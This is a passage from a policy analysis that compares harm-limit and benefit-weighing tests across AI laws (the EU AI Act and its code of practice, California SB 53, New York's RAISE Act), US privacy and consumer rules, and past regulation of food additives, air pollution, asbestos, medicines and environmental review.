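Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through technical information for users. Read literally, it excludes any risk that the provider can't reasonably reduce in these ways, so the provider never has to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty under Article 27 to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must contain: how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. None of the six concerns benefits. The organisation must notify a regulator of the results. Article 27 therefore requires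 an assessment of harms alone, but it doesn't require harm-only screening, because it sets no level of risk at which the organisation must abandon the system.

### The EU code for the most capable models

The AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately because they may pose "systemic" risks to society as a whole. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Under Commitment 4 of the safety and security chapter, developers who sign the code will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

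Before making that decision, a developer defines at least one set of risk tiers for each main type of systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer restricts, withholds or withdraws the model, adds safeguards, and repeats the assessment.

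The best reading of the code is that a model's benefits can't justify a systemic risk. Commitment 4 doesn't mention benefits, and the developer's report to the EU's AI Office has to justify why "the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". A developer might still try to bring benefits in when it sets its tiers, because the code allows "other suitable metrics" alongside capabilities. That argument is weak because the developer must show that its tiers ensure the risk is acceptable. The code's drafters also wrote that readers should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and counting a benefit to medicine would neither assess nor reduce them.

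Benefits can influence how a developer reduces risk. In the code's introduction, signatories recognise the value of safeguards that target a danger "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as reducing biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine. The limit on harm comes first, and the developer then looks for the way to meet it that sacrifices the fewest benefits.

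Anthropic signed the code in 2025. Its own policy now has it weigh benefits against risks, but in the EU it has promised to proceed only if the risks are acceptable in themselves. The two commitments conflict only if Anthropic wants to release a model whose benefits outweigh its risks but whose risks are too high under the code. Like every signatory, Anthropic drafts its own risk tiers, so the quality of the code's test depends heavily on whether the AI Office challenges weak ones.

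The code also relies partly on marginal risk. A model is exempt from the commitment to prevent theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little. But each release of a powerful open-weight model can also free other developers from a security duty.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Analysts at the State Assembly called it "much narrower" than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm.

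SB 53's duties contain no such ban. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

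The definition leaves out benefits, and the law sets no maximum probability of harm. The fictional model, with its 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, could legally go on sale if its developer published the required documents and followed its own framework. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that regulation "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". This explains why they kept the requirements light, but it gives developers no test to apply.

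SB 53 requires a developer to write, implement and "comply with" its own framework, so a test it adopts voluntarily can become legally binding. The developer must apply whatever test the framework contains, whether a harm limit or a comparison of benefits and risks. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

For risks from information that a model provides, SB 53 avoids one problem with marginal risk, which is that the baseline can rise with every model release. A developer doesn't have to count the danger from information that people can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model). If people can otherwise find the information only through a competitor's chatbot, the developer must still count the danger.

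New York's RAISE Act originally came much closer to setting a limit on risk. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the National Law Review, the original act also protected employees who reported activities that might pose an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm".

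Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the revised version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it "closely tracks" California's law in many respects. The law firms' accounts describe duties to publish, follow and report on safety measures instead of a ban on unreasonable risk.

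In American law, deciding whether something is an "unreasonable risk" often involves weighing benefits as well as harms. Under a traditional definition in negligence law, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. A developer sued under the original New York rule could have argued that its model's value to medicine made the risk reasonable. New York gave up an enforceable limit when it dropped the phrase, though that limit was perhaps less strict than it appeared.

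### California's privacy rules

California requires companies to weigh benefits when they use personal data in risky ways, including when software makes important decisions about people. Under regulations from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), a business must determine before it starts whether the risks to people's privacy "outweigh the benefits" to the people concerned, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The privacy harms it may consider include discrimination, lost economic opportunities, physical harm and distress.

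The regulations have an unusual rule that a business can't justify a project with a vague benefit such as "improving our service". It has to state a specific purpose and name the actual improvement, such as answering people sooner when they ask what data the company holds about them. Naming the improvement makes the claim easier to check, because a reviewer can find out whether people got their answers sooner. But the rule doesn't require the business to say how large the benefit is or to provide evidence that it will happen.

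A business must review its assessment at least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change. The regulations define a material change as one that creates or increases a harm or weakens a safeguard, so a benefit that never appears doesn't count. If a company promised shorter waiting times and they didn't fall, it could wait until the next three-year review to revisit its assessment, even if the lost benefit would have changed the result.

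The verdict is also only loosely binding. The CPPA describes the goal of a risk assessment as "restricting or prohibiting" data use whose risks outweigh its benefits. The company does the weighing, and an executive confirms to the agency under penalty of perjury that the company has carried out the required assessments. The agency doesn't routinely receive the full reports, but it or the state's attorney general can require the company to submit them within 30 days.

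A Colorado privacy rule, quoted by the advertising trade association ANA (2024), requires a company's assessment to demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards. A project whose risks and benefits are exactly equal would therefore fail in Colorado, though it would pass in California. Exact ties are rare, but companies are often unsure which side is larger, and Colorado, unlike California, requires them to show that the benefits are.

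### One hiring system under EU and California rules

The CPPA gives an example of a business that plans to film job interviews and let emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire, with no human involved. California's privacy rules require the business to do a risk assessment and allow it to go ahead if it finds that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. The system is illegal in the EU because Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the European Commission's guidelines apply that ban to job applicants as well as employees.

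Most hiring software is less extreme. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 applications a year and buys software that ranks them and rejects the lower half, though applicants can ask a recruiter to look again. The software saves the hospital $300,000 a year and cuts the wait for an answer from six weeks to one. It also rejects 200 qualified applicants over 50 whom a recruiter would have interviewed.

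A public hospital in the EU would have to do an Article 27 assessment. It would have to identify older applicants as an affected group, describe the risk that they would lose jobs unfairly, and explain how recruiters oversee the software and how applicants can complain. It wouldn't have to include the $300,000 or the five weeks saved. But Article 27 sets no limit on harm that 200 wrongful rejections would exceed. A different rule might stop the hospital from using the software, such as the software company's duty under Article 9 or the law against age discrimination.

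The savings may still matter under data protection law. The hospital would probably also need an assessment under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, of whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and faster hiring is relevant to that question. Since July 2026, organisations have been able to include parts of the GDPR assessment in the Article 27 one, so the same document could contain both.

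In California, a private hospital would list the software's benefits alongside its harms. It couldn't write that the software would "improve hiring", but it could list the shorter wait and the savings. The harms would include discrimination and lost job opportunities. The regulations contain no method for comparing the two, so the hospital would choose what value to put on each wrongful rejection. At $1,000 each, 200 wrongful rejections would come to $200,000, less than the $300,000 the hospital saves. At $2,000 each, they would come to $400,000, and the project would fail unless the shorter wait made up the difference. Employment law applies separately, so passing the assessment wouldn't make age discrimination legal.

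The two laws also cover different employers. Article 27 mostly applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary private employer in the EU could use the same software without such an assessment. California's rules apply to businesses, so a public hospital there would be exempt. The EU duties for hiring systems don't start until 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Californian businesses that were using such software before the rules took effect have until 31 December 2027 to complete their assessments.

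### The FTC's unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices in almost any industry, including AI. Under a test Congress set in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

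This is a form of net-benefit appraisal, but it differs from California's in two ways. The FTC has to make the case against the company, usually after the practice has begun. And the company's own savings don't count unless they reach consumers, for example through lower prices, or increase competition. In the hiring example, the $300,000 would count in California even if the hospital kept all of it.

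The FTC can apply the unfairness test to one practice instead of a whole product, which can greatly change the result. The fictional model's $40 billion in benefits far exceeds its expected harm, so the FTC could hardly call its sale unfair on those numbers. But leaving out a safeguard is also a practice. If the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of injury that consumers can't avoid and would cost them $100 million in higher prices and lost usefulness, the $40 billion is irrelevant, because consumers would get nearly all of it with or without the safeguard.

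In 2023 the FTC used this kind of argument against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the company agreed not to use the technology for security for five years.

The result can also depend on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews in bulk. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside the resulting order. It concluded that the complaint hadn't met the legal standard and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

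### Guidance for government agencies, and NIST's framework

In 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-24-10, that gave US federal agencies a fairly explicit two-stage test for AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had to stop using a system if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and they couldn't reduce those risks enough. They were also told not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

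The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aims to speed up the government's use of AI. Agencies must still assess "high-impact" systems before using them, covering expected benefits, potential effects on the public and costs. An official then signs to accept the risk, a decision that takes benefits into account but rests more on the official's judgment than on a formula.

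The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and combines both approaches. Organisations that follow it document a system's potential benefits as well as its risks and costs, and consider all of them when deciding whether to deploy it. But if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening or a risk of catastrophe, NIST advises them to stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risk. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two companies could follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

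Canada has a more mechanical process for federal agencies that automate decisions about people. Officials complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, that scores the system's potential impact. If the agency earns at least 80% of the possible points for safeguards, the score falls by 15%, so a raw score of 60% would drop to 51%. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review, human involvement and senior approval.

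In the questionnaire, officials also answer questions about the benefits they expect, the alternatives they considered and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system, which covers foregone benefits. But the four levels mainly determine which safeguards an agency needs. Even the highest level doesn't ban a system, so someone else still has to decide whether it is worth using.

### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

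None of the American laws above lets a regulator stop a developer from training a model simply because the training is too dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. Outside testers would first assess a model for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could step in if the model was found to "present unacceptable risks" (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*). In November he extended the proposal to risky training.

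Amodei's proposal belongs with the harm-led laws because the size of the risk triggers it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects simply asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, because developers and governments can change how large the risks are. Benefits still influence the rule itself, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, because they are one of his reasons for opposing a general pause, along with the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead.

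A harm-only trigger would also differ from the test Anthropic applies to itself. If Congress adopted one, Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that a model's benefits justified its risks and still have to stop. Much would depend on whether a regulator defined "unacceptable" with a number, a list of capabilities or a comparison with benefits.

A harm trigger is probably easier to use before training than a net-benefit test. The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its value to medicine or its usefulness to an attacker, but a regulator can check the developer's security and the abilities of its previous model. The November plan also includes a wait that would require neither test. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, whether or not the model is dangerous.

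## What happened when regulators of food, air, chemicals and medicines tried each approach?

American regulators have used both approaches for decades. Congress told them to judge food additives and outdoor air pollution by harm alone, but to weigh the benefits of pesticides, industrial chemicals and medicines against their dangers. Congress kept the food rules until they threatened products that many people wanted, and then changed them. The weighing rule for industrial chemicals required so much analysis that regulators rarely managed to restrict any. Weighing has worked best for medicines, mostly for reasons that don't apply to AI.

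### A ban on additives that cause cancer

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, prohibits food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Congress added a version for colourings in 1960, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025). The clause is stricter than an ordinary harm limit because it bans additives based on hazard rather than risk, with no threshold for the probability of cancer or the number of victims. An additive that causes tumours in rats at high doses is illegal even if the amounts people eat are harmless.

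In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to exempt dyes with trivial risks. It estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, posed a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans had faced that risk, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01. A federal appeals court rejected the exemption in 1987, ruling that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

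The FDA applied the clause again in January 2025, to the dye Red No. 3. FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) reports that male rats that ate large amounts developed thyroid tumours, but female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not. The tumours seem to come from a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. The heaviest consumers take in about 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, roughly 1/140 of a dose that had no such effect on the rats. The FDA concluded that the dye met its general safety standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", but that the clause still required a ban.

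The clause left the FDA no choice about the outcome, but didn't make it act quickly. The FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of thyroid tumours in rats, but companies could still put the dye in sweets for the next 35 years. The agency banned it in food only after consumer groups petitioned.

The ban probably prevents few cancers, if any, but the public loses little from it because manufacturers can use other colourings. A rule that ignores benefits does the least damage in cases like this, where the benefits are small.

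### Saccharin and pesticides

In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of the sweetener saccharin, and the FDA proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on sale in the United States, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It renewed the suspension repeatedly. Researchers later traced the tumours to a process in rats that doesn't seem to occur in people. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label.

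Congress had weighed saccharin's benefits against its harms, which its own rule prohibited the FDA from doing. Congress turned out to be right, but legislators couldn't have known that in 1977. A harm-only rule for AI would face the same kind of pressure, and probably much more if it kept a popular model off the market.

The Delaney Clause also covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed some residues whose cancer risk it considered negligible, until an appeals court ruled in 1992 that it couldn't. The clause could make food more dangerous, because it blocked new pesticides with tiny cancer risks while farmers kept using older, riskier ones. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause. The EPA must now find a reasonable certainty that a residue will do no harm. This test still considers only harm,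 but it takes the dose into account.

Congress added a narrow exception for some existing pesticide residues. EPA may allow a higher cancer risk if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger or prevents a serious disruption of the food supply. This two-stage test lets benefits raise the harm limit, but the lifetime risk can't exceed twice the normal limit.

EPA weighs a pesticide's economic and social benefits against other dangers, such as those to farmworkers and wildlife, before registering it for sale. The agency's past decisions suggest that it takes this kind of weighing seriously. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* describes a statistical analysis of EPA's choices among possible environmental standards. Other things being equal, the agency was more likely to choose a standard if it cost less or saved more lives.

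### Air quality limits that ignore cost

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national limits on common pollutants at a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. Congress had explicitly mentioned costs in other parts of the act, and the court didn't believe Congress would have used vague wording to grant such an important power. States can consider costs later, when they decide which factories, power stations and vehicles must cut their emissions.

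Some pollutants have no known safe level. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal by economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, explains that deaths from fine particles appear to rise in a straight line with concentration, starting at very low levels. A limit that eliminated the risk would therefore have to be close to zero. EPA instead chooses a level where it considers the evidence of harm strongest. In 2024 it lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

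That choice includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, but EPA has to defend it only on grounds of health and scientific confidence. If cost influenced the number, nobody outside the agency could tell. In an early review of 15 of its own cost-benefit studies, EPA complained that criteria such as "health effects thresholds" often gave it no clear place to set a limit. The law had let it fully use the results in only 6 of the 15 cases.

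EPA calculated that the 2024 limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032, with as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. It published these figures for the public but couldn't use them to choose the limit. A harm-only rule can still easily pass a net-benefit test when the harm is large and fairly cheap to reduce.

The air limits have also lasted longer than the saccharin ban. They don't prohibit any particular product, and states can look for the cheapest way to meet them.

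### Why a court overturned the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to weigh costs and benefits before restricting an industrial chemical. The agency could act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" measures that would protect people adequately.

The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979. An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That comes to about $2 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

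The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected mainly that EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with the existing rules and one without asbestos. The act required EPA to start with the mildest measure and work out the costs and benefits at each step up to a ban. EPA had analysed five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had also refused to compare the ban with a workplace that used the best available dust controls, which the judges said had inflated the ban's benefits.

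EPA had also ignored the dangers of substitutes. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban was supposed to prevent, but a study EPA had commissioned raised doubts about whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. The likely substitutes for asbestos pipes involved carcinogens too. The judges wrote that a death counts the same whichever product causes it.

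The cost per life saved was also much higher for some products than for the ban as a whole. Banning asbestos pipes would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save about a third of one life. As with the FTC's unfairness test, the result depended on whether the analysis covered everything together or each part separately.

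EPA tried to justify the most expensive bans with benefits it hadn't counted. Its calculation covered only 13 years, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and it described any lives saved later as "unquantified benefits". The judges said such benefits can decide a close case, but that Congress never intended them as "a trump card". EPA's figure for lives saved was probably too low, and the agency weakened its case by leaving out benefits it could have estimated.

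EPA did not try again to use the law to ban a chemical already on the market before Congress amended it in 2016 (Rothschild 2024). In the law's first 40 years, the agency restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, out of roughly 60,000 in use when the law took effect. Some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the requirement to weigh costs against benefits.

The ruling can't fully explain EPA's slowness, because all five restrictions came before it and EPA had already been slow for 15 years. The duty to weigh benefits against harms probably can't fully explain it either. The judges wrote that they might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles if EPA had first considered and rejected milder measures. The burden of proof seems to have mattered at least as much. EPA had to show that every milder option would fail, and the chemical stayed on sale while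 EPA tried to do so.

### The 2016 amendment

In 2016 Congress split the decision about chemicals into two stages. EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If the chemical does, EPA has to restrict it enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA considers costs and benefits when it chooses among restrictions, and it no longer has to prove that its choice is the least burdensome. It can also grant temporary exemptions for critical uses that have no safer practical alternative.

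Congress had to state that "unreasonable" excludes costs here, which New York's original AI bill did not do.

In March 2024, 45 years after starting work on asbestos, EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type still imported into the United States. The two-stage law made a ban possible, but it still allowed more time for users with few alternatives. EPA gave some chlorine factories up to 12 years to stop using chrysotile.

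### Weighing the benefits of medicines

For medicines, the burden of proof is on the seller. A company can't market a new drug until it has given the FDA substantial evidence, usually from controlled trials, that the drug works. The FDA also has to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its reviewers fill in a structured framework covering the seriousness of the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. Under each heading they record the evidence, the uncertainties and their reasons, without having to convert the benefits or risks into dollars.

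In a large trial, the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab cut patients' relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but three months later its makers suspended sales because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. Many patients said they would accept that risk, and in 2006 the FDA let the drug return on condition that doctors registered and monitored everyone who took it. A rule like the Delaney Clause, which bans any product that can cause a particular harm, would have kept it off the market.

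Several things made that judgment easier than a decision about a general-purpose AI model. The drug had one main use, and the patients who might benefit were the ones who might die. The placebo group provided the baseline, so researchers could measure how many relapses the drug prevented. Patients who disagreed with the FDA's assessment could refuse the drug. (Antibiotics fit this pattern less well, because each use can help resistant bacteria spread to other people.)

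An AI model has thousands of uses. It may help a scientist in one country and an attacker in another, and the attacker's victims may never have used it. Regulators have no world without the model to use as a control group. Trials also reveal only harms common enough to occur among the participants. The trials of natalizumab involved a few thousand people, so they could barely detect a risk of 1 in 1,000. No trial could detect a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a global catastrophe like the fictional model's.

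### The White House's cost-benefit rule

Since 1981 presidents have also required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires the benefits to justify the costs. The order directs agencies to choose the option with the largest net benefits unless a law requires something else, so it can't override a harm-only law such as the one in *Whitman*. It also directs them to consider effects that are hard to quantify but essential.

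The guidance for these calculations, Circular A-4, has changed with the party in power. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7% a year to convert future benefits into present values. The 2023 revision lowered the standard rate to 2%, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth about $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. The choice of rate could therefore determine whether a rule that prevents slow diseases such as cancer passes.

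The revision also let agencies give more weight to a dollar gained by a poor person than by a rich one, and recommended counting effects outside the United States. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025. The White House withdrew it shortly afterward, so it had little time to influence final rules.

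President Trump left Executive Order 12866 in force, but in his second term he required agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one, up from two in his first term. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) argues that this requirement effectively replaces the benefit-cost test.

### What happens when nobody prices the health effects

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which covers pollution from new gas turbines of the kind that power stations and some data centres use. The law requires EPA to consider costs when it sets turbine standards, so the lack of a monetary figure for health benefits matters more here than it would for a national air quality limit.

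The effect is easiest to see in the earlier version of the rule, which EPA (2024) proposed while it still put a dollar value on health effects. The agency used two estimates of those effects. The first two columns of figures are EPA's, in millions of dollars for 2025 to 2032, and the last shows the net result if only the costs are given a dollar value.

| | Lower health estimate | Higher health estimate | Health left unpriced |
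|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 195 | 674 | not counted |
| Harm from side effects | 88 | 169 | not counted |
| Costs | 166 | 166 | 166 |
| Net benefit | −59 | 340 | −166 |

The second column is off by one because of rounding. If health gains aren't given a dollar value, the proposal is certain to show a net loss, though EPA's higher estimate had given it a net benefit of $340 million. Leaving health out of the sum has the same effect as valuing it at zero, but even EPA's lower estimate put the health gain, after side effects, at about $107 million.

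EPA's main reason for the change was that its old figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average harm per ton, although the real harm depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. In 2024 it had no average for turbines, so it used one for industrial boilers. The criticism has some force, since the two estimates for the proposal differed on whether it would do more good than harm. An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that declining to monetise a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it, and the agency promised to resume monetising once its models were good enough.

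Resources for the Future replies that scientific panels had repeatedly supported EPA's methods, and that the costs are uncertain too. EPA's analysis supports the second point. The agency lacked data on the cheaper pollution controls that smaller turbines would use, so it used the price of a more expensive technology instead. It acknowledged that the resulting costs were probably too high but still published them to three significant figures.

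EPA also questioned whether to count health gains in places where the air already meets the national limits. It described those limits as the divide between clean air and unacceptable pollution, but the evidence on fine particles doesn't support that view. A limit marks the risk a regulator has decided to accept, and people can still die from pollution below it.

The final turbine rule was much weaker than the proposal, so the totals for the two aren't comparable. The final rule tightened the limits for some turbines and relaxed them for large, efficient ones that run less than half the time. EPA calculated that the rule would save companies $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate, or $6 million to $28 million at 7%, but reported the change in pollution only in tons. Its yearly figures add up to a 765-ton drop in nitrogen oxides by 2032 if companies build two of the large, efficient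 turbines every five years, or a 220-ton increase if they build four.

EPA therefore didn't know whether the rule would make the air cleaner or dirtier, but it reported a net saving. It also counted fuel savings over each efficient turbine's 30-year life, but emissions only until 2032.

### Does cost-benefit review favour what people can price?

Defenders of cost-benefit review believe it disciplines agencies. Fraas and colleagues argue that it gives Congress, the courts and the public the information they need to criticise a rule. The asbestos case supports them, because without EPA's figures nobody could have seen that the pipe ban would cost at least $43 million per life saved. The analysis is also cheap. EPA's early review put the average cost of a study at $685,000, about 0.1% of the minimum five-year cost of a major rule.

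Fraas and colleagues admit that administrations of both parties have issued rules they favoured without adequate analysis. The White House office that checks these analyses must also advance the president's priorities. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress could have one of its own agencies estimate the effects of major rules.

The main objection is that cost-benefit review favours whatever is easiest to price. A power company can ask a supplier what a filter costs, but pricing the illness it prevents requires modelling where the smoke goes, who breathes it, how many of them fall ill and what they would pay to avoid falling ill. Other effects, such as unfair treatment, may have no agreed price. Officials can give unpriced effects as much weight as they like, but the summary and press release give the total, and fewer people read the paragraph on unpriced effects. Fraas and colleagues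 accept this point about health effects, and it is one reason they want EPA to resume pricing them.

Analysts can reduce this bias with break-even analysis, which means calculating how large an unpriced effect would have to be to change the result. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this method. For the 2024 turbine proposal, the health gains after side effects would have had to exceed $166 million. EPA's two estimates were about $107 million and $505 million, so readers would at least see that the result depended on which estimate they accepted.

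Anthropic could do the same for Claude. If the high-end estimates of biological risk imply an added expected loss of billions of dollars a year, the benefits that only Anthropic can provide would have to be worth more than that. The company would have to explain why it thinks those benefits are that large, though it wouldn't need to price them exactly.

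## What does environmental impact assessment teach?

A cost-benefit review of a regulation combines benefits and harms in one calculation. Environmental impact assessment, which governments use for dams, roads, mines and ports, usually keeps them separate for longer. Officials first study how a project would affect its surroundings, and someone weighs the benefits later, if at all. The United States, the EU and Canada each weigh them at a different point. Researchers have also gone back to finished projects to check whether the predictions came true.

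### The American procedure

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they build, fund or approve a major project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules that set the details for more than 40 years. They are reprinted in its *Regulations For Implementing The Procedural Provisions Of The National Environmental Policy Act* (2005).

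Under those rules, an agency first screened each proposal. It kept a list of routine actions, called categorical exclusions, that normally had no significant effect and needed no study. If a proposal wasn't on the list, staff wrote a short environmental assessment. This led either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ended the process, or to a full environmental impact statement. The Council once estimated that about 95% of reviews were exclusions and less than 1% were full statements, so screening settled nearly all of them.

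In a full statement, the agency compared the project with all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and looked for ways to avoid, reduce, repair or compensate for the damage. The public had at least 45 days to comment on the draft. The agency then had to answer the comments by changing the plan, correcting the analysis or explaining why no change was needed. When it decided, it had to name the option that was best for the environment.

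The US National Environmental Policy Act doesn't set a level of environmental harm above which an agency must reject a project. An agency can approve a dam that floods a valley as long as it has properly studied the flooding. In 1989 the Supreme Court wrote that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Council on Environmental Quality (1978) accepted that an agency might decide "other policies outweigh the environmental ones", but wanted the reasons on record, because too many agencies had been producing bulky statements that no decision-maker used.

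### Why benefits couldn't cancel harms at the screening stage

The 1978 rules stopped agencies from subtracting benefits from harms when deciding whether a project needed a full statement. An effect could be significant even if the agency believed that "on balance the effect will be beneficial".

If an official assessing the fictional AI model from earlier could offset harms with benefits, they would calculate a net gain of $33.7 billion a year, record no significant harm and end the assessment. If they could not, the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths would require a full study, however large the model's benefits.

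There are good reasons for the rule. Agencies generally act to produce some benefit, and they can't know an action is wholly beneficial until they have looked at all its effects, as Smith (2012) points out in *The Good, the Bad and the Significant*. A new reservoir, for example, helps fish that like still water but harms fish that need a river. If agencies could skip the study whenever they believed a project had a net benefit, they could skip it for almost anything they wanted to build. They would also miss chances to improve good projects, for example by adding a cheap safeguard.

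Courts didn't extend the rule to projects whose only significant effects were good. In a case about a rural water supply, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of Fiery Gizzard v. Farmers Home Admin*, the judges reasoned that the "severity" of an impact refers to adverse impacts. A contrary ruling would have been expensive. According to Smith, a full statement typically costs $250,000 to $2 million and takes one to six years, while the short assessment costs $5,000 to $200,000 and takes at most 18 months.

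Economic and social harm alone didn't trigger a full statement either. The Council's example was a military base closure that affected only a region's population and incomes. An AI law that copied this trigger wouldn't require a full assessment for job losses alone.

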